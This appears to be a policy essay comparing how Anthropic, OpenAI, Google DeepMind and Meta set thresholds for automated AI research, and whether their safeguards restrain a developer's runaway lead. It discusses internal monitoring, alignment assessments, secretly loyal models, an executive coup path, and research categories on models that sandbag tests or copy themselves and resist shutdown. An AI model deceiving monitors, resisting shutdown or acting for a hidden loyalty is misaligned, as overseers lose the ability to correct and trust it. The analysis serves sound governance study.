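Anthropic published the first safety framework, and since February 2026 that framework has come close to naming a developer's lead as a danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls for stronger precautions when research is automated in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A runaway lead in AI could do both, so the precautions ought to restrain a leading developer as well as the people who might attack or misuse it, but they mostly don't.

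### How the threshold changed

In 2023, Anthropic used autonomous replication as a warning sign and had no research automation threshold. Autonomous replication means roughly that a model can earn money and keep copies of itself running without human help.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Autonomous replication | A stopgap while Anthropic worked out which threats mattered |
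| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | New risks might arrive faster than Anthropic could assess them, and other fields might be next |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Lower level: AI can do an entry-level researcher's job. Upper level: two years of progress in one | Sabotage by misaligned models, and theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | International security, the balance of power, and other threats developing very quickly |
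| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | Unchanged |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier pace | Unchanged |

In 2024 Anthropic worried that it might not keep up with its own models, and by 2025 it had more specific dangers in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required, at the lower research level, security that could stop most criminals from stealing the model and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. At the upper level, the security also had to stop state-level thieves. These requirements did not address how a rival government might react to Anthropic's progress or what Anthropic might do with its advantage.

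Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. But a footnote in version 2.2 said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable ones. The reasoning, known as the marginal risk argument, was that Anthropic's models would then add little to a danger that already existed. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

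The February 2026 rewrite built the whole policy around the problem that the footnote had treated as an exception. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

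The rewrite also removed the lower research level. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level, but admitted that the level was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A separate threshold still covers sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, but research ability alone now triggers no safeguards unless it is dramatic. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions might be sensible.

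### How much depends on "the global balance of power"

The phrase first appeared in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic has kept it since but has twice rewritten the test that follows it.

The phrase does little more than explain why automated research matters more in some fields than in others. Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it finds easier to assess than research in other fields, and neither of its tests mentions anyone's power. Deleting the phrase would not change when a model crosses the threshold or which precautions follow.

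The phrase also leaves open who would disrupt the balance of power. It could be a state that stole the model, a customer, an AI system with its own goals, or Anthropic. The recommended precautions are more specific. A developer at the threshold should be able to argue that:

- customers and thieves, including those with the backing of a powerful state, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe
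- malicious insiders will not gain much ability to cause one
- its AI systems are unlikely to cause one on their own.

A developer that upset the balance of power by lawfully inventing things faster than any state would satisfy all three.

Two other passages could give the phrase more force. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a runaway lead might well cause. Anthropic also promises that its regular Risk Reports will cover at least the threats discussed in the policy. It could therefore assess its own lead as a threat without changing the policy, but it is not required to.

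Anthropic has to compare itself with its competitors only when the risk from AI across the industry is high and it relies on the marginal risk argument to justify going ahead. The exceptions are a few promises that depend on competitors' behaviour, including one to delay development when Anthropic is clearly ahead. A developer with a runaway lead couldn't use the marginal risk argument, because nobody else would have comparable models, so the duty to make the comparison would lapse just as the lead became large.

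### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

A developer could meet the threshold in version 3.4 in either of two ways:

- **Staff replacement:** Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Doubled pace:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

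If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, AI systems that could do all their work for $5 billion would pass the staff replacement test, but systems that needed $6 billion would not, although a rich developer might still want to use them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, close to replacing its staff. The doubled pace test is therefore likely to matter first.

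That test is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the year's gain is 9 × 9 = 81, where simply doubling the gain would give 18. In general:

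**Yearly gain at double the pace = (normal yearly gain)²**

Version 2.2 used the same rule with historical estimates. The computing power used for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year. The square of 35 is 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

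In the 81-fold example, if the supply of chips grows at its usual rate, computing power provides only a threefold gain, so algorithms have to provide the other 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year.

Researchers have to speed up by a larger factor than algorithmic progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same chips takes about nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that doubling overall progress now takes about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

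The wording of version 3.0 could be read as setting a much lower threshold, and some readers thought that doubling researchers' productivity might be enough to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) ruled out that reading. Under Cotra's assumptions, AI could multiply the output of a company's researchers several times before the company met the threshold.

### What version 3.4 added to the baseline

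In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Version 3.4 keeps this baseline and also uses the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both baselines.

Suppose capabilities used to grow ninefold a year without help from AI. Good ideas then become scarcer, and the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI, but automated research keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would otherwise take two years (3 × 3), so progress is fast enough to meet the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the yearly gain would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9), so the company is far short of the threshold.

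Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It argues that if AI is only making up for a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect progress to continue at the same pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. For the same reason, version 3.4 requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to it.

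This probably makes the threshold better at detecting an intelligence explosion, but it makes it worse at detecting a lead. In the example, a rival that had not automated its research would be progressing at the slower, threefold rate. If it was three months behind and took another three months to automate, the gap would double to six months of progress at the rival's pace without the leader coming near the threshold.

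The test also compares a developer's pace with past progress, while a lead depends on where other developers are now. If every developer doubled its pace on the same day, they would all cross the threshold and none would gain a lead. A developer two years ahead of everyone else but progressing at the normal pace would not cross it.

Version 3.4 was still the current policy in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the disclosure came on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, although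 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that time.

Since 2025, Anthropic has allowed expected progress to count toward the threshold, which is one of the threshold's better features. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has kept some of those private.

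### Whom the safeguards restrain

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. After announcing that it had crossed the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It had begun some of the planned work much earlier. For example, it launched its security research projects by April 2026 and met its red-teaming goal in October.

The table shows how the main safeguards that version 3.4 attaches to the threshold apply to a developer whose lead is lawful, secure and well aligned. Anthropic plans to carry out all of them itself except the limits on insiders, which it includes in this form only in its recommendations for the industry.

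| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Does it leave the lead untouched? |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Thieves, including the best-resourced states | Yes, and it may make the lead last longer |
| Monitoring of internal development | Staff and AI systems that behave suspiciously | Yes, if the company has approved the research |
| Alignment assessment | AI systems with dangerous goals | Yes, and it may make the AI workforce more useful |
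| Red-teaming | Customers who try to get around a model's safeguards | Yes |
| Limits on insiders, including the chief executive | Employees and executives who break the company's rules | Mostly: it blocks some abuses of the lead but not authorised use |
| External review | The company, through public criticism | Yes, unless the company or a government acts on the criticism |

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has the least to do with automated research. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. It built an automated system for this and compared it with the outsiders' attempts on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026.

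Alignment assessment checks Claude for dangerous tendencies, partly by examining its internal workings. Anthropic recommends that developers also make sure nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model, which would cover the secret loyalties Forethought warns about. If a model passes the assessment, the company can trust it with more of the research, which makes the company's lead grow faster.

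Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the public constitution that describes how its models should behave. An executive who secretly changed a model's loyalties would probably leave traces in the logs. The logs could also show how much of the research AI was doing and how quickly, which a government worried about a runaway lead would want to know. But Anthropic plans to search them for misconduct, which doesn't include doing approved research as fast as possible.

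Automated research may also make monitoring harder. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, that it may lose sight of some processes as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that people may find those processes difficult to understand and control.

### Security can preserve a lead

Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects to defend its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. The attackers it has in mind include states that might be behind in AI and alarmed by an American company's lead. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly level 4 of RAND's five security levels.

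Suppose a company doubles its pace of research when a rival is three months behind, and the rival takes a year to automate its own research. By the earlier formula, the gap grows to 3 + (2 − 1) × 12 = 15 months of ordinary progress. If the rival steals the company's newest model at the end of that year, the gap falls to almost nothing. Good security therefore preserves a 15-month lead, or a 51-month lead if the speed-up is fivefold.

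Secrecy can have a similar effect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good reason, since helping competitors speed up could intensify a race. But a company that cared only about its lead would have made the same redactions, so the public can't tell from them which motive mattered more.

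Weak security would be worse, because theft can start or intensify a race, as the theft of Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*. In Armstrong's racing model, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.8. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2. The thief might also run the stolen AI without any of its developer's safeguards.

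So a developer that takes the danger of a race seriously should protect its models well from theft, but that protection won't reassure a rival that fears the lead itself.

Anthropic suggests that a credible, industry-wide safety regime, which does not yet exist, could reduce this conflict. It says that developers under such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights and could direct their security at those outside it.

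### Limits on insiders

Anthropic's position on insiders has changed a good deal. In May 2025, the security standard it then required at its lower research level did not have to protect against employees who could access the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI systems. Since version 3.0, it has recommended that developers at the much higher threshold show that even malicious insiders with maximum access could not do much more harm. This would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

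This is the only safeguard in the table aimed at the people who direct a leading developer. A chief executive who told the research systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him would presumably break the internal usage policy. If the controls work, he can't change the training alone, and the people or systems that review the change will alert others. The safeguard could block several steps in the path to a coup that Forethought describes.

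Now suppose he asks the board for permission to keep the newest model inside the company for a year, put a million copies to work on its successor, and use it to plan the company's acquisitions, lobbying and negotiations with governments. The board agrees because it expects the company to do very well. Nobody acts maliciously, breaks a rule or gets around a control. Even so, by the end of the year the company might have more power than any government could easily check, and the public might not know it.

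The recommendation doesn't cover this case because it concerns people who break the company's rules, and here the company itself has made the decision. A developer's internal usage policy could also restrict authorised uses, for instance by banning lobbying with unreleased models or requiring outside approval for it. Anthropic's recommendation doesn't specify what that policy should contain.

Enforcing the limits would also be difficult. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who implements the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the independent trust that can appoint most of the board's members. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the chair of the board, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president and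 one of its founders. A chief executive who wanted to weaken the controls would need the board's agreement to change the policy openly. The trust has the clearest power to resist, because it can also remove the directors it appoints.

### What external reviewers can do

Once a model passes the research automation threshold, version 3.4 requires an external review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see almost everything and publish their own assessment, including any disagreements with the company, but they can't stop it from training or using a model.

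In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

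Version 3.4 asks reviewers to recommend further ways to reduce the risks that the report identifies. Anthropic chooses those risks, so a reviewer who raised the danger of a lead when the report had not would be going beyond the assignment. Publishing evidence about a lead can also backfire, by helping competitors catch up or alarming a foreign government.

### Whether a company's framework should do more

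It may be unfair to expect a company's safety framework to solve a problem of international politics. A company can't negotiate an arms control treaty, inspect a foreign data centre or make promises on behalf of its government. If it slows down alone, a less careful competitor may take its place. Anthropic argues that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all leading developers and for countries to harmonise their rules. On this view, a framework should address dangers that the company's own safeguards can reduce, and leave the balance of power to governments.

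This is a good reason not to expect a framework to prevent races or preemption, but a less convincing reason for the framework to do nothing about a lead. Anthropic decides how many copies of its models work on their successors, what its executives may use unreleased models for, and how much it tells outsiders. It could state in each Risk Report how far ahead it believes it is, who directs its AI workforce, and which uses it forbids even to people with authorised access. Some of this would have to be confidential, but none of it would require a treaty, and it would be far less burdensome than a pause. Anthropic also raised the subject itself when it gave the balance of power as a reason for the threshold in its policy.

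Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its roadmap of 19 October 2026 that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the speed of AI development. The company plans to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027. Under version 3.4, however, roadmap goals are public targets on which Anthropic grades itself, not hard commitments.

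## The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, Google and Meta also have research automation thresholds, but for different reasons. OpenAI worries that its oversight will fall behind its models, Google that society will become less able to manage AI, and Meta that its safety tests won't keep up. Unlike Anthropic, none of them mentions the balance of power. But OpenAI's response is potentially stronger than Anthropic's, because it includes a halt at its upper threshold.

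### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three abilities of its models: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each ability has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of danger.

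A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

- **Ability:** the model works as a research scientist at a superhuman level.
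- **Pace:** the model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months.

OpenAI gives a new generation every four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that kept up the faster pace for six months would complete six generations instead of one.

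OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks might appear too quickly for its present oversight to identify and reduce them, and that people might lose control of the AI itself. Its description of the harm doesn't mention competitors, foreign governments or the people who would direct the automated research.

At the High level, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need later. But the only safeguard it lists for that level is protection against theft. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its newest flagship model High in November 2026. Astra has other safeguards because of its cyber abilities, but the one for its research ability, protection against theft, would help to preserve a lead.

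### Why the Critical level may come too late

Critics of the framework argue that both signs of the Critical level would come too late. By the time a model surpasses the best human scientists, it can already do what the framework is meant to prepare for. The pace test is met only after months of extremely fast progress. If "several months" means six, and OpenAI's research jumped straight to five times its ordinary pace, the company would make 5 × 6 = 30 months of ordinary progress before crossing the threshold, and more if the acceleration were gradual.

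Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. Because progress compounds, the difference between a doubling and a fivefold speedup is larger than it looks. If capabilities normally grow ninefold a year, half a year of progress would multiply them by 9 at double the pace and by 243 (9^2.5) at five times the pace.

The delay would also allow a lead to form. Suppose OpenAI and a rival are level when OpenAI's research becomes five times faster, and the rival takes at least six months to automate its own. By the earlier formula, OpenAI would be (5 − 1) × 6 = 24 months of ordinary progress ahead by the time it met the pace test. If a lead of that size could provoke an attack or tempt the company's leaders, that danger would arise before the halt began.

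The ability test might apply sooner, but OpenAI doesn't name a benchmark for it or specify which scientists the model has to surpass. It also doesn't define a generation or explain how to decide whether two improvements are equivalent. Companies now release models so often that whether a model meets the threshold could depend on which releases they count. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject while a board committee oversees them. The people interpreting these vague terms would therefore be deciding whether to stop their own company's most important work.

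One proposed remedy is to halt when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would decide when this has happened. This would be easier to check but, like Anthropic's test, it wouldn't depend on how far behind competitors were.

The question may soon become practical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need several days to complete, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system turned out to be better than human scientists, OpenAI would have reached both its goal and the level at which it must stop under its framework. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub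 Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

### What a halt would do to a lead

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Unlike protection against thieves or dishonest customers, a halt restrains the leading developer itself, but only as a side effect. OpenAI would stop because its oversight wasn't ready and could resume once it was, regardless of its lead over other developers.

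In the example, a rival working at the ordinary pace would need 24 months to catch up. If OpenAI specified and introduced its safeguards in three months, it would resume with a 21-month lead. It could also prepare them in advance and barely stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the company for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how long a halt would last.

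The framework also has a marginal risk clause, under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall danger won't meaningfully increase. Like Anthropic, OpenAI couldn't use this exception if it had a runaway lead. The halt would therefore bind it more firmly when it was far ahead than in a close race, although OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the clause.

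There is now some evidence of how OpenAI behaves when a model may have reached a Critical level, though in cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber abilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many other experiments until it could move them to more secure systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

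On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. By 17 November, OpenAI had launched two models with that rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

This is fairly good evidence that a company will accept real delays because of its own rules. But some of Astra's training and testing continued under stricter security, and the slowdown was short compared with the leads that automated research might create. In the example above, a two-week pause would shorten a 24-month lead by two weeks if the rival was working at the ordinary pace, or by ten weeks if the rival had also become five times faster.

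### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment and to reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

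On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The GPT-6.2 system card, published on 17 November, still follows the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels of the 2025 framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

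So far, OpenAI has changed its practices but not its published thresholds. The new measures are better monitoring, alignment and security, which help a company keep control of its models without limiting what it does with them. OpenAI also now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation eventually to meet the standard of a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This is the most promising change for addressing a runaway lead, but OpenAI has only begun to develop it.

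A safety case requirement could slow every generation of models, whereas a halt happens once. If a generation took four weeks and its safety case took another four, the company would progress at half the speed, so a fivefold speed-up would become a 2.5-fold one. The delay would be shorter if AI systems also prepared the documentation. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, so that its safeguards can keep pace with their abilities. That would be good for oversight, but it would also remove the delay that might have limited a company's lead.

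### Whether a lead meets OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The table applies them to a runaway lead, separating the danger that rivals will attack from the danger that the leader will take power.

| OpenAI's criterion | Rivals attack the leader | The leader takes power |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes | Yes |
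| **Measurable:** tests of a capability closely track the potential for harm | Partly | Partly |
| **Severe:** thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, if it leads to a major war | Not necessarily |
| **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful | Yes, if AI replaces the people a ruler would need |
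| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Yes | Yes, if nobody can take the power back |

OpenAI would find it hard to deny that the danger is plausible, because Pruet and colleagues, writing for the company, described how an abrupt jump in capability could lead a weaker nation to attack. Whether the danger counts as new depends on how one describes the harm. States could start preventive wars long before 2021, but they had no reason then to fear a lead that came from machines improving themselves. In judging novelty, OpenAI considers the scale of a harm and who can cause it, so a takeover by a few executives without an army is easier to classify as new.

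OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a small group took control of a rich country without killing anyone, and the economy kept growing, that might not count as severe harm. Yet OpenAI would track a cyberattack that caused enough financial damage, even if it left everyone's political rights intact. Adding the lasting loss of accountable government to the definition would close this gap, though people would disagree about when such a loss had occurred.

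The difficulty of measuring a lead is a better reason for leaving it out of the thresholds. OpenAI can test how much a model speeds up its research, but the size of a lead also depends on competitors' unreleased models, which it can't test. No test of a model can show how a foreign government would react to it either. However, OpenAI says it made self-improvement a separate category because of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" whose consequences could be hard to predict. It therefore tracks one danger of automated research that it can't measure well. The speed-up is only a rough guide to whether oversight will fall behind, and it would be a similarly rough guide to whether a lead will grow.

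Even if a runaway lead is too hard to measure to qualify as a tracked risk, OpenAI could add it to its list of research categories, which covers possible dangers that it can't yet measure rigorously or that might weaken its other safeguards. In 2025 this list included models that deliberately do badly on tests, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and nuclear weapons. Adding a lead would commit OpenAI only to studying it, improving the measurements, and publishing summaries where feasible. OpenAI hasn't listed a lead for research, and the difficulty of measurement can't explain that omission, though it may explain why a lead isn't a tracked risk.

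The framework's focus on what a model can do is probably a larger obstacle, because a lead also depends on what other developers have. OpenAI would have to assess its position relative to them as well as its models, and its current criteria don't require that.

### Google's "structural risks"

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, has two research automation thresholds in its current version, 3.1:

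- **Acceleration:** developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than it used to be.
- **Automation:** the model can fully do the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost as the team.

Google doesn't put a number on "substantially". Its automation threshold is stricter about cost than Anthropic's staff replacement test, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people.

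Google says that research ability at these levels could make misuse, misalignment and "structural risks" severe. In AI policy, a structural risk usually means harm that arises because a technology changes relations and incentives among people or states, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Races between states are a standard example, and a runaway lead would fit too. Google also worries that this ability, if not properly managed, could reduce society's capacity to deal with the risks of AI. This is broader than OpenAI's worry about its own oversight, because it could include governments and courts falling too far behind a company to supervise it.

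The safeguards mostly concern misuse and misalignment. Google suggests limiting what a model has access to, monitoring and auditing it, training it to behave as intended, and preventing large-scale misuse. Its list of factors for judging the remaining risk includes the likelihood of misuse and misalignment, but not of structural harm. Google requires this judgement before public release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. The company would therefore not have to stop improving a model that crossed the automation threshold, provided that it considered the model's security adequate.

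Google's argument for security is about outsiders who obtain the model. It warns that someone with unrestricted access and enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic if there were no defence against such systems in the hands of "threat actors". Google itself has unrestricted access to its models and far more computing power than most thieves could find, so the warning fits Google better than a typical thief, except that Google doesn't regard itself as a threat actor. There are good reasons for that exception, since Google, unlike a thief, has to obey courts. But those reasons might not reassure a rival government that feared Google's capabilities.

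When Google tests a model for misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who may work harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. When it measures research ability, however, it may use its own progress as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Although Google recognises this unusual position, it doesn't list its own use of a model's research ability as a possible source of structural harm.

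At the automation threshold, Google recommends level 4 of RAND's five security levels, but stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt it. Strong security at one company helps little if a thief can steal a similar model from another. Google may also accept weaker security if it is at least as strong as that of other models with similar abilities.

These qualifications make sense when several developers are close together, but much less sense when one is far ahead. If no other developer had a comparable model to steal, the risk of theft would depend largely on the leader's own security. A runaway lead would therefore give Google a stronger reason to adopt expensive protections alone.

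### Meta's loss of ability to evaluate AI

Meta added automated research to its framework in April 2026. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* places it under loss of control, as one way Meta might lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. In this scenario, AI development becomes so fast that new capabilities and behaviours appear before the company can test for them.

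Meta tests for this in two stages. It first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, a much lower standard than the several days of work that OpenAI's research intern can do. If the model passes, Meta uses harder tests to check whether it can either do the work of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta or substantially accelerate AI progress.

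Unlike Google, Meta suggests a way to recognise such an acceleration. A model would have to reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication. It would have to do so on at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period in each of several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. Outsiders could check much of this, because the benchmarks are public. However, models might also master benchmarks quickly because the benchmarks were easy or the developer had bought more chips. The measure is also poor at detecting a lead, since two models that score close to the maximum may still differ greatly in ability.

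If a model passes the harder tests, Meta does further analysis and prepares a safety case to decide whether the risk is high or critical. Under the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta had to stop development at the critical level. Version 2 replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta can continue once it has reduced the danger to an acceptable level. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's halt also ends once the company has suitable safeguards. Version 2 also makes the critical level easier to reach. A model used to qualify only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, but now it can qualify if further development could substantially contribute to one.

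In a footnote about loss of control, Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually come from an AI system that had stopped performing as intended. This excludes a lead that would be dangerous without any malfunction. If Meta's executives used its systems to gain power over a government, and the systems did exactly what the executives asked, nothing in this category would apply.

Meta has an implicit answer to concentrated power. It says it wants to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", and its framework still allows it to release a model's weights openly. Rivals could then run and study the model, which would shrink Meta's lead. But the framework doesn't commit Meta to releasing its strongest models, and it also allows for models that only Meta's staff can use. Meta could therefore give everyone a powerful assistant while keeping much more powerful automated researchers for itself.

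### Why developers leave risks out

Meta gives the clearest explanation of why its list of risks is short. It includes a risk only if there is a plausible causal path that it can simulate, the outcome would be catastrophic, the danger is new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that Meta's earlier framework influenced its own five criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends similar ones. This may partly explain why the frameworks of competing companies leave out many of the same risks.

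Meta says these criteria make its framework practical and allow it to base decisions on evidence. It accepts that harms outside them, such as those that unfold gradually, can be serious, and says it deals with them through other processes. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve. These arguments are reasonable, because if a framework covered every harm a powerful company might cause, staff would have trouble testing for any of them, and a promise to stop would mean little if almost anything could trigger it.

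The requirement that a risk can be simulated doesn't clearly exclude a lead, though. *AI 2027* used tabletop exercises to explore how companies and governments might behave, and a developer could run similar exercises with former officials playing its rivals. The results would be weaker evidence than those of a cyber test, in which a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. They could still show what kinds of advantage alarm people most and which disclosures make matters worse.

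Leaving a danger to "other processes" works only if some other process deals with it. Meta already has teams that handle fraud or harmful content, for example. But most of the company would regard a growing lead as success, and its sales staff, investors and researchers would all have reasons to want a bigger one. Probably nobody will ask when the lead becomes dangerous unless that is someone's specific job.

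The table compares the thresholds, with Anthropic's included for reference.

| Developer | Research automation threshold | Stated reason | Does the developer name a lead or concentrated power as a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Threats to international security and the global balance of power | It names the balance of power, but not its own lead |
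| OpenAI | **High:** AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. **Critical:** AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces new generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Oversight could fall behind, and people could lose control of AI | No |
| Google | AI makes progress substantially faster, or can do any research team's work at a similar cost | Society could become less able to manage AI, and misuse, misalignment and structural risks could become severe | No, although "structural risks" could include both |
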